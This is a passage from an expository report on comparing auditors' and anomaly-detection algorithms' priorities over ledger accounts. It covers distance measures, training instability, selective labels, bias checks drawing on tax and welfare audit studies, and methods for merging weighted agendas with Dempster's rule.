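Dropping the minus signs of negative weights can also make the distance between agendas small. In the earlier example with a6 and a7, this left the algorithm with weights of 0.6 on {tax, revenue, other expenses} and 0.4 on the full set. Its distance was then zero from an auditor who uses the full set in the opposite sense. With the minus sign kept, the weights are 0.6 and −0.4 and the distance is 0.57. The formula still works with negative weights, but its maximum rises from 1 to 1.41.

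Importance and direction can also be reported separately, as *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) does for explanations of models trained on field trials from several years. In one comparison, the overlap between the five most important features was only 0.43, but the directions of the features' effects agreed at 0.83. For an auditor, a disagreement about direction is probably more serious. Two detectors may both rely on tax, but if one treats high tax shares as suspicious and the other as reassuring, they will send the auditor to different entries.

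Weight on the full set creates another false match. If an auditor and an algorithm both put 0.4 there, the formula counts this as agreement, even though the auditor assigned the weight as a precaution and the algorithm learned it because it reduced errors in training.

A simple check is to remove the weight on the full set, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and calculate the distance again:

| | Distance with the full set | Distance without it |
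|---|---|---|
| Auditor and Algorithm A | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Auditor and Algorithm B | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Both distances increase, so the weight on the full set had obscured part of the disagreement. The agendas also become comparable, with the auditor's the coarsest, Algorithm A's finer, and Algorithm B's the finest. They were incomparable before only because of the full set. But if an auditor wants to sort by every account, this weight is a real preference and should stay in.

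### How large a distance is large

The opposite problem is that two agendas can be far apart and still work in the same way. An algorithm considers many overlapping sets of accounts, and different weights on them can produce the same scores. In the toy ledger, once a9 is corrected, every process that posts nothing to personnel expenses debits mainly cost of sales, and no process debits both. The agendas {personnel expenses} and {cost of sales, personnel expenses} therefore produce the same groups. If one training run put all its weight on the first and another put all its weight on the second, the learned agendas would be 0.71 apart, but every process would have the same outlier degree in both.

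Before training, a researcher can look for candidate sets that produce identical groups and keep only the smallest set. Sets that produce nearly identical groups will remain, and these are likely to be much more common in a large ledger. Some of the distance between an algorithm and an auditor may therefore depend on the training run.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared feature importance across 190 pairs of training runs. The average overlap between the five most important features was 0.80 and 0.76 for two methods based on decision trees, but only 0.38 for a simple neural network, which is fewer than three features in common out of five. The most important features also differed substantially between kinds of model, although the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

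Correlated features make this worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable between runs and complete at the same time. In one experiment, researchers trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds, and 23 per cent of feature pairs had an unstable order. The accounts in a ledger are always correlated, so rankings of them are likely to have the same problem.

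This is part of what statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes methods that collect these models and report a range for each feature's importance instead of a single value. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) shows why one model is not enough by comparing the feature ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 nearly equally good ones. The correlation was 0.71 on one dataset but −0.22 on another, where the best tree tended slightly to rank features in the opposite order from the larger set. On both datasets, the best 100 trees gave a ranking much closer to that of the full set.

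A distance between an auditor and an algorithm therefore needs two baselines, the distance between runs of the algorithm and the distance between auditors. A researcher could train the algorithm 20 times, which gives 190 pairs of runs, and record the agendas of ten auditors, which gives 45 pairs of auditors. Comparing every run with every auditor gives another 200 distances. The typical distance in this last group can then be compared with the other two:

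| Typical distance between runs | Between auditors | Between runs and auditors | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | The algorithm's priorities really are different |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | The algorithm differs from an auditor about as much as a colleague does |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | The learned weights are too unstable to support a conclusion |

These numbers are invented, since nobody has published such distances for auditors. The framework paper's agendas can still show how a baseline can help. Algorithm A's agenda originally belonged to a second auditor. If we treat it that way again, the two auditors are 0.20 apart, while Algorithm B is 0.59 from one and 0.55 from the other. With only one pair of auditors, this is suggestive at best.

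Changing only the random seed may make the algorithm look more stable than it is. The researcher should also vary the training entries and the number of intervals, because another researcher could reasonably have chosen different ones. If an auditor states a noticeably different agenda a month later without new information about the client, that difference also belongs in the baseline.

Baselines are equally useful for comparing groups and flags. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) puts the majority vote of the human participants in the model's place to estimate the best score a model could get. An audit firm could measure how well each auditor's flags agree with the majority vote of the other auditors, and then check whether the algorithm's flags agree with the majority as well.

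The researcher should use the same measures for the baseline and the comparison, and preferably more than one. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated explanations of the same model's outputs seemed stable by an ordinary measure of distance. But on one dataset, the most important feature differed in 32 to 43 per cent of the comparisons between runs, so an auditor who read only that feature would often have seen a different reason.

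If an algorithm's weights vary greatly between runs but its groups and flags do not, the data cannot determine the weights. It then makes more sense to compare the groups and flags with the auditor's, and to treat any single set of learned weights as one of several equally good descriptions of the algorithm.

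## Finding out what a disagreement means

Suppose an algorithm's agenda is much further from the auditors' agendas than theirs are from one another, and repeated training runs give nearly the same result. Its priorities really are different, but the distance doesn't show whose are better. In the invented ledger, Algorithm B flags process a6 and the auditor doesn't. The process credits inventory and debits mainly cost of sales, which is how companies often record goods leaving the warehouse. The distance is 0.59 whether the goods left and the flag is a false alarm, or they didn't leave and the auditor missed an error.

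Agreement between the algorithm and the expert doesn't show that either is right, especially if the algorithm learned from experts' past decisions. If a firm's auditors have never looked closely at inventory, their files contain no confirmed inventory errors. An algorithm trained on those files will probably give inventory little weight, so its agenda will match the auditors' and both will miss the same errors.

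Amsterdam ran a similar risk with Smart Check, a system for screening applications for social assistance. The city explains in a public register that the model used 15 historical data points to learn which applications were likely to need further investigation. Staff had presumably decided which past applications needed investigation, so the model could have learned their mistakes along with their knowledge.

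A disagreement has six likely causes:

| Cause | Sign in the comparison | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The disputed entries share a source, a conversion step or an odd value | Correct them from the original documents and compare again |
| Chance | The disputed entries have little in common, and the gap is no larger than between two auditors or two training runs | Repeat with new entries, a new training run and the same auditor on another day |
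| Different questions | Each list does well by its own standard | Score both lists by the same outcome |
| Accidental pattern | The algorithm gives weight to a feature that no auditor can explain | Test the algorithm on another year or another client |
| Stand-in for a protected trait | Flags fall much more often on one group of people | Compare how often each group's correct entries get flagged |
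| Expert's blind spot or bias | The algorithm gives weight to a feature that the expert ignores, or the expert treats similar cases differently | Examine random entries that the expert passed over, and show the expert one case in two versions |

A disagreement can have several causes at once. It makes sense to check for wrong data first, because rereading a few documents takes little time. Most of the other checks require knowing which entries were actually wrong, and audit teams seldom know this for a whole ledger.

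### Selective labels

An audit team finds out whether an entry is wrong only if somebody examines it. The team therefore has true outcomes, or labels, only for entries that somebody selected, and those are not typical of the ledger. This *selective labels* problem favours whoever did the selecting. If auditors chose every examined entry, every known error is one they caught. The errors they missed look like normal entries, so an algorithm that flags one appears to have raised a false alarm.

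The problem can get worse if the algorithm is also used to choose whom to examine next. The Municipality of Rotterdam used a model to rank people on benefits, invited those with the highest scores for an interview, and rebuilt the model every year with the latest findings. Unless a city also investigates people with low scores, it will have little evidence for correcting such a model's mistakes about them.

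The remedy is to examine a random sample that includes items neither side flagged. Suppose an auditor and an algorithm each flag 100 entries in a ledger of 100,000, with 50 in common. The audit team examines all the flagged entries and 300 random others:

| Flagged by | Entries | Examined | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Auditor only | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
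| Algorithm only | 50 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 99,850 | 300 | 1 | 333 |

The algorithm caught slightly more errors than the auditor (35 against 30), but the one error in the random sample of 300 entries suggests that both missed about 333 others. This estimate is very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 1,840 errors. Even if the team had found no errors in the sample, there could still be almost 1,000 in the rest of the ledger. An error-free sample of 3,000 would lower that limit to about 100, and a firm may need to pool samples from several clients to reach that size. The people examining the entries should not know whether the algorithm or the auditor flagged them.

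Some tax authorities already audit random samples of taxpayers. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected US taxpayers alongside audits that the tax authority had chosen for other reasons.

Italian data allow a partial substitute. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, studied about 19 million tax returns from sole proprietors, of which the tax authority had audited about 2 per cent. The authority has five years to audit a return, so inspectors sometimes pass over a return one year and audit it later. The return doesn't change in the meantime, so the later audit shows what an earlier one could have found. But inspectors also chose which returns to audit later. The results were much like those of other audits, but they cannot show what is in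 the returns that nobody audited.

### Experts and algorithms tested against outcomes

Battaglini and colleagues used these later audits to test whether an algorithm could improve on the inspectors' choices. They trained it to predict how much evasion an audit would detect. The tenth of audits with the lowest predictions accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the evasion detected. Replacing them with the most promising of the later audits would have raised detected evasion by as much as 39 per cent. Replacing them with average audits would have raised it by only 6.5 per cent. Much of the larger gain therefore depends on how well the later audits represent other unaudited returns.

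An experiment in Dakar, Senegal, avoided selective labels. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared ways of valuing property for tax. In 47 neighbourhoods, officials estimated each property's rental value themselves. In another 47, an algorithm calculated it from satellite images and features that officials had recorded, such as the state of the fence. The researchers also tested a simpler algorithm that used no information from officials. Licensed assessors independently valued a representative sample, which gave 2,289 properties for the comparison.

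The first algorithm reduced the gap between the recorded values and the assessors' values by 45 per cent compared with the officials, and the simpler one by 56 per cent. The officials were still less likely to overvalue the cheapest properties.

The researchers also used the assessors' values to calibrate the algorithms, so any habits the assessors shared would make the algorithms look better. Testing the algorithms on properties left out of the calibration does not remove the effect of shared habits. In a more convincing check, the researchers recalibrated the algorithms with values from their own surveys. These versions were less accurate but still outperformed the officials.

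Tax inspectors in the same country did much better against a different algorithm. Inspectors can use information that isn't in the files, although *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) warned that their freedom to choose cases also allows misjudgement, bias and corruption. In an experiment reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), inspectors selected half of Senegal's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 per cent less evasion.

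Another version of the paper by Bachas and colleagues gives 18 points and 89 per cent, while *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figures of 17 points and 47 per cent. The inspectors did better in both versions, but the size of their lead is less certain. Inspectors may also have put less effort into cases they had not chosen, which would make the algorithm's choices look worse than they were.

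Knebelmann and colleagues suggest why the two Senegalese results differ. The tax inspectors were highly skilled, and nobody had been able to fit the risk score to known cases of evasion. The property officials were temporary employees with four days of training, and the algorithms had been trained on 4,916 professional valuations.

A detector trained without any confirmed errors is more like the Senegalese risk score than like the property algorithms. If it disagrees with an experienced auditor, there is no good reason to presume the detector is right. A detector trained on a large random sample of checked entries would deserve more trust.

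### Wrong data and chance

The Dakar experiment also shows how bad data can cause a disagreement. During calibration, the algorithm with the extra property features explained 90 per cent of the variation in the assessors' values, compared with 86 per cent for the simpler one. But it did worse in the field because officials entered some of the features wrongly. An audit team can test for this by having a second person record the same details for a sample of disputed entries. In the invented ledger, a second recording would have caught the copying error in a9.

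Chance has a larger effect than many people expect, because experts often disagree with one another. An older study of legal documents gives a good idea of how much. Before Verizon bought MCI, 225 attorneys reviewed the companies' documents to find those relevant to a request from the US Department of Justice. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, later had two new teams review 5,000 of the documents and two commercial systems of the time sort the whole collection. This table shows how well each agreed with the original attorneys, with κ calculated from the paper's counts:

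| Reviewer | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 76% | 0.16 |
| Team B | 72% | 0.15 |
| System C | 83% | 0.25 |
| System D | 84% | 0.29 |

As with flags on ledger entries, raw agreement means little here, because someone who marked every document irrelevant would have matched the original attorneys on 90 per cent of the sample. Still, the systems agreed more closely with the original review than the new teams did, so a system's disagreement with that review is only weak evidence that the system was wrong.

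The two teams disagreed about 1,487 documents. A senior litigator who did not know the original decisions sided with Team A on 796 of them and Team B on 691, so neither team was much more reliable than the other by this standard. But the litigator judged only about 375 of the disputed documents relevant, and so sided about three times in four with whichever team had called a document irrelevant. The litigator's verdict was also an opinion, and Roitblat and colleagues did not think that anyone had a reliable record of which documents were truly relevant. One of the systems had also learned partly from the litigator's decisions.

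The researchers attribute some of the variation to tiredness and wandering attention, which do not affect software. Verboven, Berrevoets and colleagues also found signs that experts in another field decide inconsistently (*Autoencoders for strategic decision support*, 2020). An audit team can measure an auditor's consistency by mixing entries the auditor has already judged into new work, without saying which they are. If the auditor reverses a fifth of the earlier judgements, a similar rate of disagreement with an algorithm may need no further explanation.

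### When the two answer different questions

An auditor and an algorithm can rank entries differently without either being mistaken, because the auditor may rank them by the probability of an error and the algorithm by the expected error in euros. An entry with a 10 per cent chance of a 50-euro error has an expected error of 5 euros, while an entry with a 1 per cent chance of a million-euro error has an expected error of 10,000 euros. The auditor would rank the first entry above the second, and the algorithm would do the reverse.

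American tax audits show how much the choice of question can matter. Elzayn and colleagues looked at people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. Using the random audits, they trained one model to predict how much each person had overclaimed in credits and another to predict the total amount of tax underreported. They then let each model choose 1.45 per cent of claimants for audit, the same share that the tax authority chose:

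| Selection method | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority's own selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the target reversed the racial difference because the two models selected returns with different kinds of error. Of the returns chosen for total underreporting, 84 per cent understated business income and 4 per cent wrongly claimed a dependant. Of those chosen for overclaimed credits, 31 per cent understated business income and 33 per cent wrongly claimed a dependant.

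The tax authority's selection looks much more like the second row than the third, and public documents describe its main programme for these audits as a search for ineligible credit claims. Much of the disagreement between its selection and that of the model for total underreporting therefore comes from a policy choice, and better predictions of overclaimed credits would not remove it.

An audit team should check what the algorithm was trained to find and what the auditor is looking for before comparing their results. If the targets differ, the team can retrain the algorithm on the auditor's target. Any disagreement that remains needs another explanation.

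### Accidental patterns and protected traits

An algorithm can learn a pattern that was true only by accident. Suppose one careless clerk at the Utrecht branch made most of the known errors in a ledger. The algorithm may give the branch code a high weight, which works until the clerk leaves. An auditor who knows the company would probably ignore the code. Testing the algorithm on the next year's entries, or on another client's, would show whether the pattern holds.

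Removing the branch code and retraining is a weaker check. If the algorithm's accuracy hardly changes, the code may have been useless, or a related feature such as the branch's bank account may have taken its place.

The same kind of substitution can bring in a protected trait that isn't in the data. The American tax authority doesn't record race, but Elzayn and colleagues estimate that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They inferred race from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against people who had reported their race elsewhere. Among credit claimants who had underreported similar amounts, Black claimants were still more likely to be audited, so differences in underreporting can't fully explain the gap. They also found suggestive evidence that some features, such as indirect measures of child custody, predict errors better for one group than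 another.

In Rotterdam, the stand-ins were easier to recognise. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city's algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. The Pulitzer Center reports that journalists reconstructed the system and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The city had suspended it in 2021 after a critical external review. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

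Amsterdam ran such tests and revised Smart Check when the results showed bias. But according to the Pulitzer Center, some biases remained in a pilot with real applications, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. A model that passes a test on old cases should therefore be given the same test on new ones.

A feature can stand in for a trait and still predict errors. For example, people who speak little Dutch may make more mistakes on Dutch forms. Such a feature would pass a check of accuracy alone, so the team also needs to compare how often the algorithm flags people in each group who did nothing wrong.

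### An expert's blind spot or bias

Experts can overlook a great deal without knowing it. Roitblat and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which attorneys searched 40,000 documents about a train that had failed to stop. The attorneys thought they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but had found about 20 per cent. One reason was that the railway's side had written about an "unfortunate incident" while the victims' side had written about an "accident" or a "disaster". A colleague with the same search habits would not have noticed the gap, but a random sample of the documents the search had not retrieved could have revealed it.

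Bias is easier to detect with an experiment, because researchers can change one detail and keep the rest the same. In Dakar, Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties and asked them to estimate what each property was worth. The officials valued the same property 31 per cent lower when the description said that the owner was retired, although retired people in the area did not own cheaper properties or have lower incomes. An audit firm could similarly show auditors the same entry with two different names for the person who posted it.

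Officials undervalued expensive properties in the photographs as well as in the field. They had nothing to gain from undervaluing the properties in the photographs, so the researchers concluded that the main cause in the field was limited knowledge rather than favours to owners, perhaps in return for bribes.

### Testing whether the expert knows something more

An expert who ignores a feature may have better information that is not in the data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this, which uses pairs of cases that are identical on every feature available to the algorithm but that the expert treated differently. Any algorithm using only those features must score both cases the same. If the expert is right about such pairs more often than expected by chance, the expert is probably using information the algorithm doesn't have.

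With X for the features, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's decision, the test starts from the hypothesis

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that, for cases with the same features, the expert's decision gives no further information about the outcome. The researchers pair up matching cases and count the expert's errors. They then flip a coin for each pair and swap the expert's two decisions if it comes up heads, count the errors again, and repeat this many times. If random swapping almost never produces as few errors as the expert made, they reject the hypothesis.

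They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine features such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital within 30 days of going home:

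| Decision rule | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Both rules were more accurate overall than the doctors, though the stricter one would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. The doctors still knew something that the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes differed. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of these 44 pairs. If they had chosen at random within pairs, the probability of a result at least this good would have been less than one in ten billion.

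For instance, doctors may have asked whether patients took blood thinners, which the score ignores. The test can't identify what information the doctors used, and it doesn't show that the extra information had a large effect. Swapping the decisions in all 1,000 pairs would have added 80 errors among 2,000 patients, or four percentage points.

Formal concept analysis makes such pairs easy to find in a ledger, because the algorithm cannot distinguish entries that are in the same group under the full set of features. Exact matches become rare when there are many features, and the researchers warn that their method does not extend naturally to such data. Near matches are less reliable because the auditor may be responding to the small difference between the two entries.

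Selective labels can also make a useless expert pass this test. Suppose an auditor flags one entry in each pair at random, and the team examines only the flagged entries and counts the others as correct. Every error it finds is then on an entry the auditor flagged, so every informative pair counts in the auditor's favour. The problem was much smaller in the hospital study, because specialists who had not made the admission decision usually decided whether to treat a patient urgently, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. To avoid the problem, an audit team would have to examine both entries in each pair.

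### Fraud signal or night shift?

Suppose a detector trained on past reviews gives a weight of 0.3 to an entry's posting time, and the auditor gives it none. The detector flags many entries posted between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Someone committing fraud might wait until colleagues have gone home. But suppose the company also has a small night team, most of them recent migrants. The posting time may simply identify them.

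The audit team first checks the times, because the system might record the time at a head office in another country, or post recurring entries automatically overnight. If the weight almost disappears once the team corrects these entries, the data caused the disagreement. If the weight remains, the team changes only the posting time on some flagged entries and runs them again to confirm that the detector responds to the hour.

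Next, the team looks at where the training labels came from. Suppose the ledger has 90,000 daytime entries and 10,000 night entries, and 1 per cent of each group is wrong. Past reviewers distrusted night entries, so they examined 10 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of the daytime ones. They would have found about ten errors in the night entries and nine in the daytime ones. If the detector treats unexamined entries as normal, errors seem ten times as common at night, even though the true rates are the same.

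New random samples avoid this problem, but comparing day with night is not enough, because different people work at those times. Fortunately, the night team sometimes covers day shifts, and some day staff work late. The auditors examine 500 random entries from each combination. These are four results they might get:

| Errors: night team, by day | Night team, at night | Day staff, by day | Day staff, at night | Likely meaning |
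|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | Errors are more common at night, whoever posts the entry |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | The hour stands in for the night team |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | Late postings by day staff are the warning sign |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | The pattern probably came from the old labels |

If one sample of 500 had 5 errors and another had 20, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred comparisons. A difference between 5 and 8 would be very weak evidence that the underlying error rates differ.

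Even the first result could come from tiredness rather than fraud, so the auditors have to read the entries with errors. Missing documents, or people approving their own postings, would point towards fraud, while swapped digits would point towards tiredness. The second result may only mean that the night team has harder work. If it handles most of the foreign invoices, the auditors should compare its error rate on those invoices with the day staff's.

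The team also compares false alarms. Suppose the detector flags 400 of the night team's 8,000 correct entries and 900 of the day staff's 90,000. The night team's correct entries are then five times as likely to be flagged, at 5 per cent against 1 per cent. This could happen even if late postings predict fraud. The team can retrain the detector without the posting time and count again. If the gap remains, another feature, such as the user name, is probably identifying the night team.

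The auditor's weight of zero still needs explaining. If late postings by day staff are the warning sign and the auditor never thought to check them, the auditor has a blind spot. But the auditor may already know which late entries a manager had asked for, and distrust only the others. To find out, the team can examine pairs of late entries that match on every recorded feature but of which the auditor flagged only one. If the errors are mostly in the flagged entries, the auditor has better information than the posting time.

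## Acting on a disagreement

An audit team that finds a gap between its own agenda and an algorithm's can correct the algorithm, revise its own agenda, send the disputed entries to a second reviewer, or merge the two agendas. The choice depends mostly on the cause of the gap. Correcting the algorithm is appropriate when the gap comes from bad data or accidental patterns, and revising the team's agenda is appropriate when the auditors have a blind spot. Merging makes sense only when there are good reasons for the priorities in both agendas.

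### Correcting, revising and referring

An algorithm is easiest to correct when its weights are readable. In Boersma and colleagues' detector, the team can set one agenda's weight to zero and work out the effect by hand. In the earlier example with three equally weighted agendas, process a7 scored 0.63 and a1 scored 0.57. If the team removes the set of all six accounts, both score 0.49. Only that set included inventory, so without it the detector can't tell a7, which credits inventory, from an ordinary sale. The team may therefore prefer to replace the six-account set with a smaller one that includes inventory.

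XGBoost and neural networks have no such weights, so the team has to correct the labels or the features and retrain the model. It should then extract the agenda and repeat the comparison, in case the retrained model relies on a related feature instead.

Revising the auditor's agenda is reasonable when checked entries show that the auditor has been missing errors. A high weight in the algorithm alone is not enough. The team can estimate the extra work beforehand. On the invented ledger, an auditor with the agenda {tax, revenue, other expenses} has four processes to check, and adding inventory makes it five. On a real ledger, one more account could add thousands of entries, and the team would have to decide which other checks to drop.

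A second reviewer is most useful when the disputed entries have no obvious pattern. If the auditor and the algorithm each flag 100 entries and agree on 50, there are 100 disputed entries, which take about 17 hours to review at ten minutes each. The reviewer should get them in random order, mixed with some undisputed entries, and without either verdict. A colleague who shares the auditor's agenda will tend to side with the auditor, so someone with a different agenda is a better choice. If most of the disputed entries involve the same account, the team can save time by examining a sample and using the result to settle the question for all of them.

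### Merging plain lists of accounts

The two simplest ways to merge crisp agendas are to keep the accounts that everyone named, which gives the *common agenda*, or to keep the accounts that anyone named, which gives the *distributed agenda*. Boersma and colleagues illustrate both with three invented auditors, called P, Q and R here. With five intervals, these are the processes that stand alone:

| Agenda | Accounts | Processes alone in their group |
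|---|---|---|
| Auditor P | tax, revenue, inventory | a4, a6, a7, a10 |
| Auditor Q | tax, revenue, cost of sales | a4, a6, a10 |
| Auditor R | tax, cost of sales | a4, a10 |
| Common | tax | a4, a10 |
| Distributed | tax, revenue, cost of sales, inventory | a4, a6, a7, a10 |

The common agenda suits a team with little time because it singles out only the processes that every auditor would single out. If the team is more worried about missing something, the distributed agenda suits it better, since it singles out any process that at least one auditor would.

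Merging agendas can give different results from merging lists of flagged entries. Suppose an auditor uses only cost of sales and an algorithm uses only other expenses. The auditor puts process a3 in a group of seven and the algorithm puts it in a group of three, so neither flags it and a merged list would omit it. The distributed agenda, which merges their two agendas, puts a3 in a group by itself because no other process has the same combination of values.

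The common agenda can have the opposite effect and drop a process that both sides flagged. An auditor with the agenda {tax, revenue} and an algorithm with the agenda {inventory} both single out a6. The two agendas share no account, so the common agenda is empty and puts all twelve processes in one category, which removes a6, the only process they agreed on, from the list. A team that uses the common agenda should add back any process that both sides flagged.

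Some features should stay out of the merged agenda. Boersma and colleagues (2022) let auditors declare features irrelevant, such as the race or gender of the people involved in a transaction, which might be excluded to avoid discrimination. The group can drop a feature if any member rules it out, or only if all members do. If the aim is to prevent discrimination, one objection should be enough. The team should also remove such features after merging, since a distributed agenda would otherwise bring back any that the algorithm uses.

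### Merging weighted agendas

With weighted agendas, we take one set from each agenda and multiply their weights. For the common agenda, the product goes to the accounts that the sets share. We repeat this for every combination of sets and add up the results. For two agendas m₁ and m₂, the merged weight of a set Y is

m(Y) = sum of m₁(A) · m₂(B) over all A and B with A ∩ B = Y.

This is the *unnormalised rule*. If two sets have no account in common, the product of their weights goes to the empty set, and the total weight there is the conflict, K. *Dempster's rule* sets the weight on the empty set to zero and divides the other weights by 1 − K, so they add up to 1 again. For the distributed agenda, the product goes to the set of all accounts in either set, so the empty set gets no weight unless both agendas already gave it some.

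The framework paper applies these rules to the three auditors whose weighted agendas served as the auditor, Algorithm A and Algorithm B in the distance calculations:

| Set | Common agenda | Distributed agenda |
|---|---|---|
| {tax} | 0.8 | 0 |
| {tax, revenue} | 0.12 | 0 |
| {tax, revenue, other expenses} | 0.072 | 0.432 |
| All six accounts | 0.008 | 0.568 |

The figures are correct. The shared accounts include more than tax only if the first auditor's set is the full one, which has weight 0.4, and the second auditor's set is larger than {tax}, which has weight 0.5. The product is 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 goes to {tax}. Every set in the example includes tax, so there is no conflict, and Dempster's rule gives the same result as the unnormalised rule.

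The choice of rule greatly affects the grouping. With a threshold of 0.5, the common agenda leaves two processes alone in their groups and the distributed agenda leaves nine.

The common agenda also nearly eliminates the weight that auditors put on the full set as a precaution. The three auditors put 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 there, but the common agenda has only the product of the three, 0.008. In effect, the rule treats weight on the full set as the absence of an opinion, so any auditor's definite opinion overrides it. In the 2022 version, however, the third auditor gave a plain list of three accounts, and the 0.1 was there because that auditor's opinion counted for slightly less than the others', not as a precaution.

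Boersma and colleagues justify multiplying the weights by assuming that the parties are independent. If they aren't, multiplying them will overstate confidence in the merged agenda. Suppose an algorithm trained on the first auditor's past decisions has exactly the same agenda, with 0.6 on {tax} and 0.4 on the full set. Merging the two raises the weight on {tax} to 0.84, although the algorithm has added no information. With ten such copies, the weight would be 0.9999. An audit team should not treat an algorithm trained on the team's own files as an independent party.

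### How Dempster's rule conceals a conflict

Suppose an expert puts 0.9 on {tax}, an algorithm puts 0.9 on {revenue}, and each puts the remaining 0.1 on all six accounts. The rules give:

| Set | Unnormalised rule | Dempster's rule | Distributed agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| {tax} | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0 |
| {revenue} | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0 |
| {tax, revenue} | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| All six accounts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

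The expert and the algorithm disagree almost completely, with a conflict of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and divides the other weights by 0.19, so {tax} and {revenue} each rise from 0.09 to 0.47. The result looks like a balanced compromise. A supervisor would get exactly the same result, with zero conflict, from an expert who was undecided between tax and revenue and an algorithm that put all its weight on the full set.

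A small point of agreement can make the result even more misleading. Suppose the expert and the algorithm each put their remaining 0.1 on {inventory} instead of the full set. None of the other combinations overlap, so the conflict is 0.99, and Dempster's rule gives {inventory} a weight of 1. Inventory becomes the entire agenda, even though both sides considered it minor. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this objection to the rule in 1979, using an example about two doctors' diagnoses.

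Boersma and colleagues say that normalising lets a group ignore completely contradictory agendas and give more weight to what its members agree on. This is reasonable if the contradictions are a small part of the total. They also offer the unnormalised rule for cases where the empty set should keep its weight. This is the best answer to the problem because it keeps the 0.81 visible. But they interpret that weight as a preference for putting everything in one category. Neither the expert nor the algorithm has that preference, so it makes more sense to read the weight as a warning.

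The unnormalised result is not much use for sorting entries because, at a threshold of 0.5, it puts all twelve processes in one category and leaves nothing to check. Dempster's rule produces categories at that threshold. The categories for tax and those for revenue each score 0.526, so together they single out a4, a6 and a10. At a threshold of 0.53, these categories disappear.

The team should therefore calculate the conflict before merging and report it beside any merged agenda. It can also set a limit in advance and keep two lists if the conflict exceeds it. If the team has time for 100 entries, it could take the top 50 from each list and fill any places left by duplicates with the next entries down.

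A disagreement can easily stay below a limit on conflict by accident, because putting weight on the full set lowers the conflict. If the expert and the algorithm had each put 0.6 on their preferred account and 0.4 on the full set, the conflict would have been only 0.36. Removing the full set and rescaling, as in the check on distances, gives a conflict of 1 in both cases.

A team could also decide in advance how much to trust each side. The usual method is to move part of the less trusted side's weight to the full set. If the team halves the algorithm's 0.9 on {revenue} to 0.45 and puts 0.55 on the full set, Dempster's rule gives tax 0.83 and revenue 0.08, a result largely determined by the team's decision about trust.

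The same method backfires with the distributed agenda. The full set now gets 0.595 instead of 0.19, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 by itself, and the number of processes standing alone rises from three to nine. Trusting the algorithm less would give the team more to check. With this agenda, the team would do better to leave out a party it does not trust.

### Changing priorities before merging

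The rules so far treat each person's agenda as fixed, but people who discuss a case often change their minds about what matters. The 2022 paper by Boersma and colleagues allows for this by recording which features each person would accept in place of others. In its example, Auditor P would replace cost of sales on Auditor Q's list with other expenses. Auditor Q would accept either inventory or other expenses in place of inventory on Auditor P's list. Pooling the two rewritten lists gives {tax, revenue, inventory, other expenses}, and keeping only the features they share gives {tax, revenue, other expenses}. Both results include other expenses, although neither auditor started with it. Process a7 is in a category by itself under the pooled list but not under the shared one.

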